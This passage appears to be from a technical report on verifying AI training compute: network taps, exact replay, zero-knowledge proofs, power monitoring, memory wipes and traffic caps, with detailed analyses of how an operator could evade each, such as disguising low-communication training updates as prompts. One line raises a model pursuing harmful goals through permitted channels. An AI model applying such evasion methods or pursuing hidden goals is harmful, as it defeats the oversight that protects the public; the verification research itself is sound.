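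When exact replay is impossible, the auditor can test whether the difference between the replay and the prover's copy is small enough for rounding to explain. *DiFR* (2025) frames this as a statistical test of whether the operator followed the declared specification or used something else, such as different weights or lower precision. The test works for stored chatbot answers because the prover's copy still has to match the digest exactly, and only the replay is approximate. It does not help a prover who has discarded its gradients and must regenerate the exact bytes. Tolerating small differences also lets a dishonest prover hide some information in them.

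Training is harder to repeat because thousands of GPUs contribute to every update, and a difference in one step carries over into all the later ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much training slows down when it is made exactly repeatable, using a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. Each step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass through the model's attention layers.

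That test did not include tensor parallelism. In separate measurements, the all-reduce that tensor parallelism uses inside a server was not repeatable for messages above 128 MB. The settings that made it repeatable reduced bandwidth by 64% to 89%. A tap between pods would not record these exchanges, but their rounding affects the gradients it does record. The researchers propose writing a faster all-reduce with a fixed order of addition.

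All-reduces between servers were repeatable with NCCL's ordinary settings, which is encouraging because taps can reach this traffic. But the test used only two servers. If each contributed a single sum, the result was bound to be the same, since adding two numbers in either order gives the same answer. A test with three or more servers would be more informative.

*Verde* (2025) instead makes training repeatable with a library of operations, RepOps, that fixes the order of floating-point calculations so that different GPUs produce identical results. Several trainers then run the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement. The method works as long as at least one trainer is honest. For an audit, the library may be more useful than the referee, because a prover is unlikely to let other organizations run its entire training job. But the prover would have to use the library during the original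 run, since the auditor cannot impose a fixed order afterwards.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The procedure above requires the closed facility to handle the prover's weights and training data. A *zero-knowledge proof* could make that unnecessary. This cryptographic method lets the prover convince the verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviews the existing systems. Some prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Others prove each update during training, usually for small additions to a finished model, and can combine these proofs into one certificate. A third kind certifies some property of the training, for example that a saved model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chose. The computation needed for that proof does not depend on the length of the run, but a good score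 does not establish how the prover trained the model.

These proofs take far more computing than the work they verify. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that needs 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion weights correctly processed 2,048 tokens. Checking only a random sample of requests reduces the computing needed. A hundred GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day, and if all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that violations made up less than 0.028% of the requests. However, such systems calculate with exact integers, so they prove an approximation of what the GPU did.

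Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove the arithmetic a GPU actually performed, including its rounding. Before training, the prover commits to a full specification of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, its GPUs compute digests of six intermediate tensors in each layer at every step. Taps between servers independently record digests of the gradients and activations that pass them.

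When the verifier challenges a step, the prover reruns it on its own GPUs and gives the results to a proof program. For each large matrix multiplication, the program recomputes only 4,605 randomly chosen entries and checks that their inputs and outputs match the earlier commitments. If an error affects 1% of the entries, the calculated probability of missing it is about 10⁻²⁰. The program is more likely to miss errors that affect fewer entries.

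Without the taps, the prover would make every commitment and could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. Any sampled value that crossed between servers therefore has to appear in both the prover's commitments and the tap's.

The choice of hashing boundary also affects how much computation the proof takes. If one digest covered a 1 GB exchange, the prover would have to hash the whole gigabyte again to check a single number, which would take about 10¹¹ elementary constraints. The researchers instead have the tap build a *Merkle tree*. The tap hashes small pieces of the exchange, then hashes the digests together in pairs until only one remains. To show that a piece belongs to the tree, the prover needs only that piece and one digest from each level. With 16 KB pieces, the check takes about 2 million constraints.

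The proposal would remove the closed facility and the verifier's replay machines. It would still need the taps, stored weights and exactly repeatable training. For a run that costs $100 million on a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Computing digests of intermediate tensors | $0.5–1.5 million |
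| 10,000 proofs of a single operation | $120,000 |
| 500 proofs of one layer's forward or backward pass | $30,000 |
| 100 proofs of six consecutive layers | $36,000 |
| 10 proofs of a full training step | $140,000 |

The first figure extrapolates from the test on eight GPUs, and the estimates of the computation needed for proofs assume a speed that the researchers have not yet measured on these calculations. A proof of one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. If 1% of the steps in a run were false, ten full-step proofs would have less than a 10% chance of covering a false step. The plan therefore relies mainly on the 10,000 checks that need less computation, each covering one operation in one step.

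As of June 2026, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs actually use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one the riskiest part of their plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the plan. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. It would cover only the initial training of dense models, leaving mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning for later.

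## What can the records prove about a training run, and what can they not?

An auditor whose every challenge has succeeded still has to decide what those results establish. One agreement might need only the modest conclusion that certain data crossed a certain link, while another might need to know that nobody trained a model in the building at all. The stronger the claim, the more the verifier needs besides the digests:

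| Claim | What the verifier needs besides the digests |
|---|---|
| These bytes crossed this link in this period | The preimage, and a genuine tap on the right fibre |
| A declared training step produced them | An exact replay, and proof that the work was done here |
| No other large distributed run used the tapped links | A tap on every path, and an explanation for every sample |
| Total training compute stayed under a limit | An agreed way of counting, and a record of every contributing run |
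| The model or data had a given property | A reliable test for that property |
| No training took place in the facility | An account of all the accelerators' time and memory |

### These bytes crossed this link

A digest alone does not reveal even the type of content, as Cankaya points out, so the verifier cannot tell gradients from a software update. Data that hashes to the digest shows which bytes passed the tap, and the digest's arrival time shows that those bytes existed by then.

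Even this claim fails if the tap is on the wrong fibre. A prover could connect the tap to a spare laser that sends harmless traffic while the real link carries a secret job, and every digest would still match. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling and of everyone who enters the data centre.

### A declared training step produced them

The digest doesn't show what produced the bytes, which could have come from a secret job or a random number generator. To connect them to a declared step, the auditor must replay that step exactly. In a LessWrong discussion of Cankaya's proposal, *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, one reader objected that a single unrepeatable component in the software would prevent this, and that any update could introduce one. Cankaya replied that common inference programs already give repeatable results. The reader accepted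 this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first, and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

A successful replay shows that the declared computation yields the recorded bytes, but not that the tapped accelerators performed it when the traffic was recorded. A prover could complete the declared run earlier at another site, then send the stored gradients over the tapped links while using the accelerators to train something else. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a general defence, in which the prover's computation must depend on random bits from the verifier. In training, those bits could set the order in which the model reads its data, so the prover could not compute the gradients in advance.

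Another site could still compute them live and send them in. But in the earlier worked example, with 4,096 accelerators in 16 pods, the prover would have to bring in tens of petabytes a day, and taps on the external links would almost certainly detect that much traffic.

### No other large run used the tapped links

To support this claim, the verifier needs a splitter on every link that a secret job could use, and the prover has to account for every sample. A prover would send secret traffic through any gap.

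In the worked example, each pod has 256 links of 400 Gbps to the others. If one link per pod had no splitter, a secret run of the same size could send each pod's 1,500 GB of gradients over it in 30 seconds. Each step would take about 55 seconds instead of 25, but the taps would record none of the run's traffic despite covering 99.6% of the links.

The records can also have gaps if computing and storage traffic use the same switches, because a prover might send gradients along a storage path that has no tap. Cankaya suggests putting several taps along a path to expose unexpected routes. Even complete coverage provides no evidence about a run that stays inside one rack, because its traffic never reaches a tapped link.

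### Total training compute stayed under a limit

Many proposed rules use the total number of operations in training to decide which models need oversight. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* notes that enforcement currently depends on developers' own reports. With taps, an auditor could independently count the training steps from the gradient exchanges and replay a sample of steps to confirm their size. At six operations per weight per token, each step of the worked example's 400-billion-weight model takes 3.84 × 10¹⁹ operations. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would therefore allow about 260,000 steps, or 75 days of training.

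The two sides would first have to agree on what to count. To save memory, operators often discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which raises the total to about eight operations per weight per token. If the repeated work counts, the same limit allows only 195,000 steps. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in such accounting could create loopholes.

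The count also fails if it omits part of the model's history. A prover could train a model elsewhere for two months, then load it into the monitored cluster and continue. Every step in the cluster would replay correctly, but the total would leave out the first two months. For a model the prover claims to have trained from scratch, the verifier could require random starting weights generated from a seed the verifier supplied. Baker and colleagues also warn that violations too small to count separately can add up to a large one. They suggest a lower threshold for each part of the check, such as half the overall limit.

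### The model or its data had a given property

A prover can accurately declare a forbidden run. In an example from Baker and colleagues, it submits its real training data, which contains prohibited biological sequences, and hopes the verifier will not notice them. Taps help ensure that the facility examines the real data and model, but whether it detects the violation depends on the test it runs.

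The facility can check whether a model is on an approved list simply by comparing digests. Deciding whether a new model is dangerous, or whether an answer helped someone do something forbidden, takes judgement. Cankaya would give some of this work to AI "inspector agents" inside the facility. The verifier could also repeat an audit years later with better software if the prover still had the data, so a prover would have to disguise a violation well enough to pass future tests too.

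Some of these tests could run inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that current TEEs are better suited to limited checks on a single GPU than to certifying a full frontier training run. A TEE might therefore be used to test a finished model, and tap records to connect that model to the run that produced it.

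Even an accurate record may not reveal a dangerous model. A reader comment in *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute* raised the case of a model that pursues harmful goals through permitted channels. Its traffic would match the digests and replay correctly, because the declared model produced it.

### No training took place in the facility

The verifier needs to know what the machines did with their spare computing power and memory, and taps alone cannot establish this. A single server can train a small model without sending anything across a tapped link, so an accelerator that sends no traffic may be idle or working at full speed.

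Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale work, partly because smaller violations are hard to distinguish from statistical noise, so at best the verifier could conclude that no *large* training run took place.

### Accounting for idle accelerators

Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, which compares the computing a cluster could have done with the amount its declared jobs used. They prefer to track computing because electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to track easily. Cankaya's version, *resource accounting*, would simulate how much memory and arithmetic the declared jobs used and compare that with the tokens or gradients the cluster produced. As of June 2026, Cankaya knew of other researchers working on this, but they had not yet published results.

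Accelerators never reach their theoretical maximum speed, so the auditor has to estimate how fast they could realistically have run. Small errors in that estimate matter in a large cluster. If it is uncertain by 5%, the operator of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could hide the work of 5,000 of them. At the speed Meta reported for its H100s, 5,000 accelerators could repeat the training run for its 405-billion-weight model in about seven months.

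Counters inside the chips could measure activity directly, but the prover controls the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that relying on those counters would require tamper-resistant connections and trustworthy monitoring software, which do not yet exist. Sensors on the power supply avoid this problem.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with a Rogowski coil, which measures current from outside the wire. A program that had learned the patterns of idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording those patterns, the program can miss later training.

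*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the repeating rhythm of training steps in simulated power readings for a whole facility. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of runs.

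In small training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. Scher and Thiergart had suggested a slowdown of only 20%, but nobody has yet confirmed the newer figures in a large data centre. Both methods look for training where the operator has declared only inference or idle time. A secret run would be harder to detect at a site that already had a declared training run.

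### Memory wipes

A secret training run has to store its weights between steps. If the verifier could make the prover erase every machine's memory, the run would lose its progress unless the prover had already sent a copy of them elsewhere. Taps on the storage and external links would record that transfer.

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey for Amodo Design, reports a test of a *proof of secure erasure*. The prover fills its memory with data that the verifier can predict, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. If the prover has kept a secret model in part of the memory, it will be missing some of that data.

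Sending 500 TB of random data to a rack over a 400 Gbps link would take nearly three hours, so Amodo's machine generates the data itself from a seed. The value at location *n* is

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*pₖ*)),

where *H* is a hash function, ‖ joins values end to end, and *p*₁ to *pₖ* are locations whose values the machine has already computed. A prover that discarded a value would have to rebuild many others to recover it. In Amodo's calculation for ordinary server memory, the processor can compute 40,900 hashes before a one-millisecond deadline, but rebuilding a challenged value takes at least 65,536.

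On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the program erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached disk. Amodo then measured hashing speeds on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs and used them to estimate that the program would take 43 minutes on a four-GPU tray in a GB200 rack, not counting disks.

Disks are much slower to wipe. Amodo's test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second but averaged 160 MiB per second while filling 1 TB. At that rate, the 15 TB in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours to fill. Including disks in a weekly wipe would raise its share of the machines' time from about 0.4% to 14%. samdorey proposes writing to several disks in parallel and studying designs that keep storage outside the trays.

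The prover would have to erase all the machines at once. Otherwise, it could move the secret data from one to another. It would also have to leave some memory intact for the operating system and drivers, which Amodo expects to reduce to less than 1 GiB per machine. If each tray kept 1 GiB and the prover could hide data there, 4,096 accelerators in trays of four would retain 1.1 TB, more than the 810 GB occupied by the weights of Meta's 405-billion-weight model. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to erase it.

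Cankaya also considers challenging a server's memory during normal operation to check that the server holds the model the prover claims. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A well-placed timer could in principle detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a data-centre network.

### Reinforcement learning

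In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. If an operator generates 16 answers for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 84% of the operations. Much of the run would therefore resemble ordinary use of a model by customers in the records from a power meter or a tap.

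Taps could still provide some clues. Answers to customers leave through the external links, but answers generated for training can stay inside the cluster. If a 256-GPU pod could send 385,000 tokens per second but sends only half that while drawing full power, the prover would have to explain the difference. Repeated weight updates would be another clue, because machines generating answers for training need them, while an ordinary chatbot service has much less reason to keep reloading its model.

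The prover could weaken both clues by training on answers it had already sent to customers and by updating only a small addition to the model. The agreement would also have to specify whether generating answers counts as training. If the prover generated 16 answers for each one it used, counting generation would multiply the total by about six. Cankaya leaves open how important secret reinforcement learning would be.

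### Runs across several data centres

Training a model across sites would send gradients over external links that normally carry much less traffic. If the worked example had eight pods at each of two sites, each site would send the other 800 GB per step, an average of 256 Gbps. Eight pods answering customer requests would send about 6 Gbps.

One reader in *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute* suggested monitoring both sites and requiring every digest that leaves one to match a digest arriving at the other. The taps at both sites would have to divide the traffic into the same blocks for the digests to match. Cankaya would treat each site as an "island", require the prover to be able to explain the traffic entering and leaving it, and record random samples from the fibres between sites.

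If one site had no monitoring, the auditor could not replay the combined gradients, because they would include contributions from unknown computations. The prover would therefore have to open every participating site to inspection. Cankaya acknowledges that long-distance links would be hard to secure, but expects future clusters to be large enough that operators probably won't need several sites for pretraining.

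### Encrypted traffic

An audit can still work when traffic has ordinary encryption, because the operator can save the keys and give them to the closed facility later. Cankaya reports that operators often decrypt customers' traffic before it reaches the data centre. As of April 2026, accelerators from Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq did not encrypt the traffic between them.

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the encryption keys may exist only inside the protected hardware and disappear when the session ends, in which case neither the operator nor the chip's maker can recover them. The digests still establish which encrypted bytes crossed the link, but nobody can connect those bytes to a training step. A customer could therefore rent the machines and train a forbidden model without the operator knowing.

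Cankaya considers three solutions. The operator could leave the tapped links unencrypted, but customers would lose the hardware's protection against a dishonest operator. The checks could run inside the TEE, but a rival state might not trust the chip's maker. An active tap could decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which would add complexity and probably delay. The choice may soon become more pressing, because Cankaya expected efficient encryption of traffic between NVIDIA's servers to need Rubin or a later generation, and NVIDIA is now shipping Rubin.

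### Undeclared sites

Taps cannot record traffic in a data centre the verifier does not know about. A LessWrong reader raised this objection, and Cankaya agreed that the problem was important but treated it as outside the proposal. Another reader warned that strict monitoring could worsen the problem by encouraging operators to move serious work to unmonitored machines.

Baker and colleagues reason that a rational prover will cheat wherever detection is least likely. Suppose taps give a 99% chance of catching a secret run at a declared site, but inspectors and intelligence agencies have only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. If both options are equally practical, the prover will choose the hidden site, so the overall chance of detection will be about 30%, and better taps would not raise it.

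### When a check fails

A failed check may result from cheating, a flipped bit or a software fault, and the digest doesn't show which. Some causes are easy to identify. If one bit of a 4,096-byte packet changed on its way through the tap, the auditor can try all 32,768 single-bit changes to the prover's copy until one reproduces the digest. Cankaya's work on exact inference also helps, because an auditor who can reproduce rounding can rule out rounding differences as a cause.

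In *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, one reader accepted that capturing traffic was an engineering problem but wrote, "I don't see what you'd build to fix attribution." The reader argued that a prover could hide violations among the false alarms and let the verifier get used to dismissing them. If one honest record in a thousand fails its check, the verifier would expect about 100 failures in 100,000 records, give or take 10. Ten violations would raise the total to about 110, which would not stand out.

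Cankaya's proposed stages of deeper disclosure could help. For example, the prover might first submit neighbouring records, then machine logs, and finally allow a supervised rerun of the job. Investigating each of the 110 failures could expose the ten violations even though the total looked normal. But each investigation would take time and might reveal some of the prover's secrets, so the procedure can work only if false alarms are rare.

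The objection is therefore most serious for inspector agents, which have to judge what a model's output means and will sometimes be wrong, and less serious for digest comparisons, where engineers can trace and fix recurring faults. The day-long power test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so running it daily on 100 honest clusters would produce about 36 false alarms a year, few enough to investigate one by one.

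Baker and colleagues treat working out who is responsible for a confirmed violation as a further step. If a customer trained a forbidden model on rented machines, the verifier would still have to establish whether the operator or its government knew.

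## Would measuring or capping the volume of traffic be enough?

Hashing and replay are burdensome for both parties, so a verifier might prefer a device that only counts bytes. In the earlier worked example, a 256-GPU pod in training sent an average of 480 Gbps to other pods, while a similar pod answering customers' requests sent less than 1 Gbps. A counter on the pod's external link could distinguish the two without reading the traffic, so it would work even if the prover encrypted it. A device that capped the traffic rate could stop ordinary training.

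Scher and Thiergart proposed such a limit in 2024. The most detailed version so far is Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from 2026. Lucid Computing sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Nobody had built the design or tried to defeat it when the company published the brief, and an AI research tool generated the appendix that contains the numbers. The main results follow from the formulas in the appendix, but some of the assumptions are doubtful.

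### Pods that can only answer requests

The design is for a site whose operator says it does only inference. Each pod is the smallest group of machines that can efficiently serve the largest permitted model. Lucid Computing's example pod is one NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs and 13.5 TB of GPU memory. The example model has 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. At one byte per weight, the model fills 6 TB, and the rest of the memory holds users' conversations.

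A traffic shaper, which is standard network equipment, limits each pod's external link to 1 Gbps in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router sends each customer request to a randomly chosen pod. The pods have no other connections, so the operator cannot choose which pod receives a given piece of data. Inspectors would check the machines for hidden network cards, especially wireless ones.

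The cap comes from an estimate of the most traffic an honest pod could need. The model uses 400 billion weights per token, and reading one prompt token takes two operations per weight. At 360 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the rack can read 450,000 tokens per second. That is 1.8 MB of text per second, or 5 to 6 MB with packaging. Requests full of images could bring in 30 to 60 MB per second. Lucid Computing estimates the output at about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1 to 2 MB. A cap of 1 Gbps, or 125 MB per second, is therefore at least twice the worst case.

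The output figure looks low, because it allows only 10 to 20 bytes per token. At Cankaya's figure of 250 bytes for a streamed token, the pod would send 25 MB per second, which is still well under the cap. A site that handled only text could accept a cap of 250 Mbps. That would quadruple the slowdown for anyone trying to train, since the slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap.

### A model too large for one pod

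Lucid Computing asks how long it would take to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times as many as the model the pods serve. Training takes 8 bytes of memory per weight with the most memory-efficient published methods and about 16 with conventional ones, including gradients and the optimizer's running averages. One copy of the model would therefore need 480 to 960 TB, which is the GPU memory of 36 to 71 pods. Those pods would have to exchange data over the capped links throughout every training step.

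The company analyses three strategies: conventional training, which it considers in two forms, low-communication training, and a decentralized pipeline.

| Strategy | Main traffic on the capped links | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, gathering weights when needed | 120 TB into each pod per step | 100,000 times or more |
| Conventional, with a pipeline across pods | Activations, plus 3.3 TB of gradients per pod per step | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
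| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Activations between the pods that share a copy | 1,500 to 8,000 times, and at least 350 |
| Decentralized pipeline (SWARM) | Activations passed to any pod that holds the next layers | At least 350 times |

In the first row, receiving 120 TB would take 11 days at the cap, while the computation for that step takes about nine seconds. The last two strategies avoid most of the gradient traffic but still have to pass activations from pod to pod. For them, the slowdown is

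*τ* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*),

where *τ* is the number of tokens per second that one pod could train on without restrictions, *S* is the number of pods in the pipeline, *b* is the number of bytes per token that cross each boundary, and *β* is the cap. Each token crosses *S* − 1 boundaries forwards and the same number backwards. The fraction *f* is the share of pods that hold the layers a given activation needs. Since the router picks pods at random, the sender has to transmit everything about 1/*f* times before it reaches a suitable one.

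If the prover also uses the slower memory attached to the processors, each pod can hold 30.5 TB, so *S* is 16 and *f* is about 1/16. With *τ* at 12,000 and activations compressed fourfold to 8 KB, the formula gives a slowdown factor of about 370. Lucid Computing rounds this down to its headline figure of at least 350. The factor would fall to about 140 if stronger compression and an unusually narrow model both worked, which nobody has shown at this scale.

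### How firm is the figure of 350?

Random routing contributes a factor of 16 to the slowdown, but the prover might find a way around it. Lucid Computing acknowledges that a prover who could choose which pods sit behind which router could put the same layers in every pod of a group. Any pod the router picked would then be suitable, and the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25. The company therefore wants the auditor to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. Moving the stored layers would take 30 to 70 hours each time.

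The limit may be easier to get around than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the sender transmits a whole payload before learning which pod received it. If a pod could reply after the first few bytes, the sender could break off and try again after sending very little data. To prevent this, the router would have to receive each request in full before choosing a pod, which the brief does not specify.

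These details matter because the prover can make up for a slowdown with more chips. The company's reference run would take 110 pod-years without restrictions. With a 370-fold slowdown, a fleet of 10,000 pods would need about four years and $50–100 billion worth of GPU time. With a 25-fold slowdown, the same fleet would finish in just over three months. But 10,000 pods contain 720,000 GPUs, several times more than any company has disclosed using to train one model.

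The ratio also depends on how fast the chips would train without the cap. Lucid Computing assumes 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for each rack. For comparison, Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes the largest run by the open-source project Marin, which trains a model with 535 billion weights that uses 23 billion of them per token. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the plan was to perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in about three months on 11 racks of the same type. That is about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for each rack, a ninth of the speed Lucid Computing assumes.

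A leading AI company would probably get more computation out of its racks than Marin does. At Marin's speed, the slowdown would be only about 40-fold instead of 370-fold, but the run would take just as long under the cap because the links would limit its speed. The years and pod counts are therefore better measures of deterrence than the slowdown ratio.

### Training that seldom communicates

All of these estimates assume that the model is too large for one pod. If each pod can hold a complete copy, the prover can use *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, explain the method. Each of *M* groups of accelerators starts from the same weights, *θ*, and trains separately for *H* steps, reaching its own weights *θₘ*. A coordinator then averages how far the groups have moved:

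Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*).

A second optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every group resumes training from the updated weights. With *H* set to 500, the groups exchange updates once for every 500 exchanges in ordinary data parallelism. In a later variant, the groups send the update in fragments while they continue training, which replaces the bursts of traffic with a steady flow.

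Waiting too long between exchanges can harm the model. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small test on two machines. Lengthening the interval from 128 to 512 steps cut total traffic from 94 to 23.6 GB but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.35 to 36.37. Ordinary training reached a perplexity of 34.13.

The groups can also use fewer bits for each number in the update. Douillard and colleagues found that 4 bits worked almost as well as 16 for a model with 2 billion weights, but 2 bits raised the prediction error by 32%. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre and concluded that an update needs between 1 and 5 bits per number. The 1-bit figure comes from the early part of training a small language model, and the same encoding failed on a tiny model trained to completion.

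*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google used these methods to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The technical paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run. In controlled tests with up to 9 billion weights, models trained this way matched conventionally trained ones.

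*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run spread across the internet. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, carrying the remainder over to later rounds. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. The previous largest effort was Consilience, a 2025 model with 40 billion weights, whose first run scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing.

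Lidin and colleagues report that the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time computing, with 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of work. They give each participant's link speed as no more than 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. These figures are not quite consistent, because the published compression settings imply that one update is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbps would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. Under a 1 Gbps cap, the downloads would take five minutes, and the GPUs would still be computing about 80% of the time.

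Lucid Computing's appendix puts the largest public low-communication training runs at about 10 billion weights, though Covenant-72B had already exceeded that. It still used only about one-eightieth of the computation that went into Meta's 405-billion-weight model. Nobody has published a low-communication run near frontier scale.

### A low-communication run under the cap

In the earlier worked example, 4,096 accelerators trained a model with 400 billion weights, completing a step every 25 seconds. Suppose the prover regroups them into 57 racks of 72. The training state takes 6.4 TB at 16 bytes per weight, so each rack can hold a whole copy.

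With an ordinary all-reduce, each rack would have to send almost 1,600 GB per step. At 1 Gbps that takes three and a half hours, so the cap would slow training about 500 times. With DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers, an update is 200 GB. If the racks exchange updates every 500 steps, each has 12,500 seconds to send one, which requires

200 GB × 8 / 12,500 s = 0.128 Gbps.

The run would use about an eighth of the cap in each direction and lose almost no time. It could exchange updates every 100 steps and still stay under the cap. If the chips were ten times as fast, as Lucid Computing assumes, exchanging every 500 steps would need 1.28 Gbps, and the cap would make the run 28% longer.

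Random routing would do little to stop pods from averaging their updates. It works against a pipeline because only a few pods can use a given activation, but here every pod needs the same average. A computer outside the pods could request each pod's update, average them, and send the result back in pieces disguised as prompts. Late or missing pieces would do little damage, since Reddy found no clear harm when each site missed 2% of the rounds. This calculation suggests that a model that fits in one pod could still be trained efficiently across many despite the router and cap, although Lucid Computing writes that they would prevent this.

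A device that only counted bytes might not detect the updates either. A pod legitimately streaming text at Cankaya's 250 bytes per token sends about 0.2 Gbps, which is more than the updates would take. The incoming updates would produce more traffic than normal text prompts, but the prover could say that customers were sending images.

The quality of the resulting model is less certain. The example model is more than five times larger than Covenant-72B, and its training uses 57 copies. Douillard and colleagues got slightly worse results with 16 copies of a small model than with eight. They expected the difference to shrink with larger models and more training data.

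### Models near the present frontier, and fine-tuning

Lucid Computing limits its claim to models larger than the ones the pods serve. A model of the same size is an intermediate case. Training the 6-trillion-weight example would take at least 48 TB of memory, which is too much for one GB200 rack, but a copy would fit in two if the prover used all their fast memory. With activations of the same size as before, the company's formula gives a slowdown by a factor of about 25, without any tampering with the routers.

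Below about 1.7 trillion weights, the most compact training state fits in one rack's GPU memory, and the cap offers little protection against low-communication training. Marin's model is well below that limit, which will rise as racks gain memory. NVIDIA's planned Rubin Ultra rack, with about 150 TB, could hold the complete training state of the 6-trillion-weight model even by the conventional estimate. The design depends on a pod having too little memory to hold that state, which would no longer be the case if a verifier allowed such racks as pods.

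Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do not require a larger model. The company excludes them from its claim when they take place within one pod, but the prover could also spread reinforcement learning over many pods. Some pods would generate answers while another trained a small addition to the model. If the addition had 6 billion weights at 16 bits each, sending it to a pod at 1 Gbps would take about a minute and a half. Sending all 6 trillion weights at one byte each would take more than 13 hours, so the cap would hinder frequent updates to the full model but not to a small addition.

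### Compared with hashing and replay

Lucid Computing accepts that taps with replay would give stronger guarantees if they worked as intended. But its own design doesn't require giving the verifier access to weights or customers' data, or making the computation exactly repeatable.

| | Traffic cap with random routing | Hashing and replay |
|---|---|---|
| Secret run of a model far larger than a pod | Slows it by tens to hundreds of times | Exposes it when the auditor samples its traffic |
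| Secret run of a model that fits in one pod, using many pods | Slows it very little | Exposes updates disguised as prompts or answers |
| Secret training within one pod | No effect | Records only what enters and leaves |
| Declared training run | Must take place outside the capped pods | Can confirm it, once exact replay of training works |
| Demands on developers | Rebuild their service around single-purpose pods | Use repeatable software, keep records, submit data to a closed facility |

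The difference is clearest in the second row. If disguised updates made up a third of the records from a pod, an auditor who challenged 12 records at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one disguised update. The prover could not produce a prompt that would make the declared model generate its bytes.

The simpler scheme would require developers to give up a good deal. Many AI services now search the web or run code while answering. Under the cap, a program outside the pod would have to do these tasks and return the results as a new request. The router would probably send that request to a different pod, which would have to read the whole conversation again. If a conversation grew steadily to 100,000 tokens over 100 such requests, the pods would read about 5 million tokens instead of 100,000. Lucid Computing allows for the extra bandwidth but says the effect on performance needs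 more research. It expects modest changes for plain text services and much more disruption for fine-tuning, interactive debugging and experimental research code.

Baker and colleagues list workload classification only among the less robust mechanisms that could supplement their six layers. Lucid Computing likewise presents its design as a first phase, to deploy while engineers develop replay. Lucid's design and replay would work well on the same link, because a pod limited to 1 Gbps in each direction produces so little traffic that one device able to hash 400 Gbps could cover 200 pods, counting both directions.

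## Who has to trust the tap, and can rivals share one?

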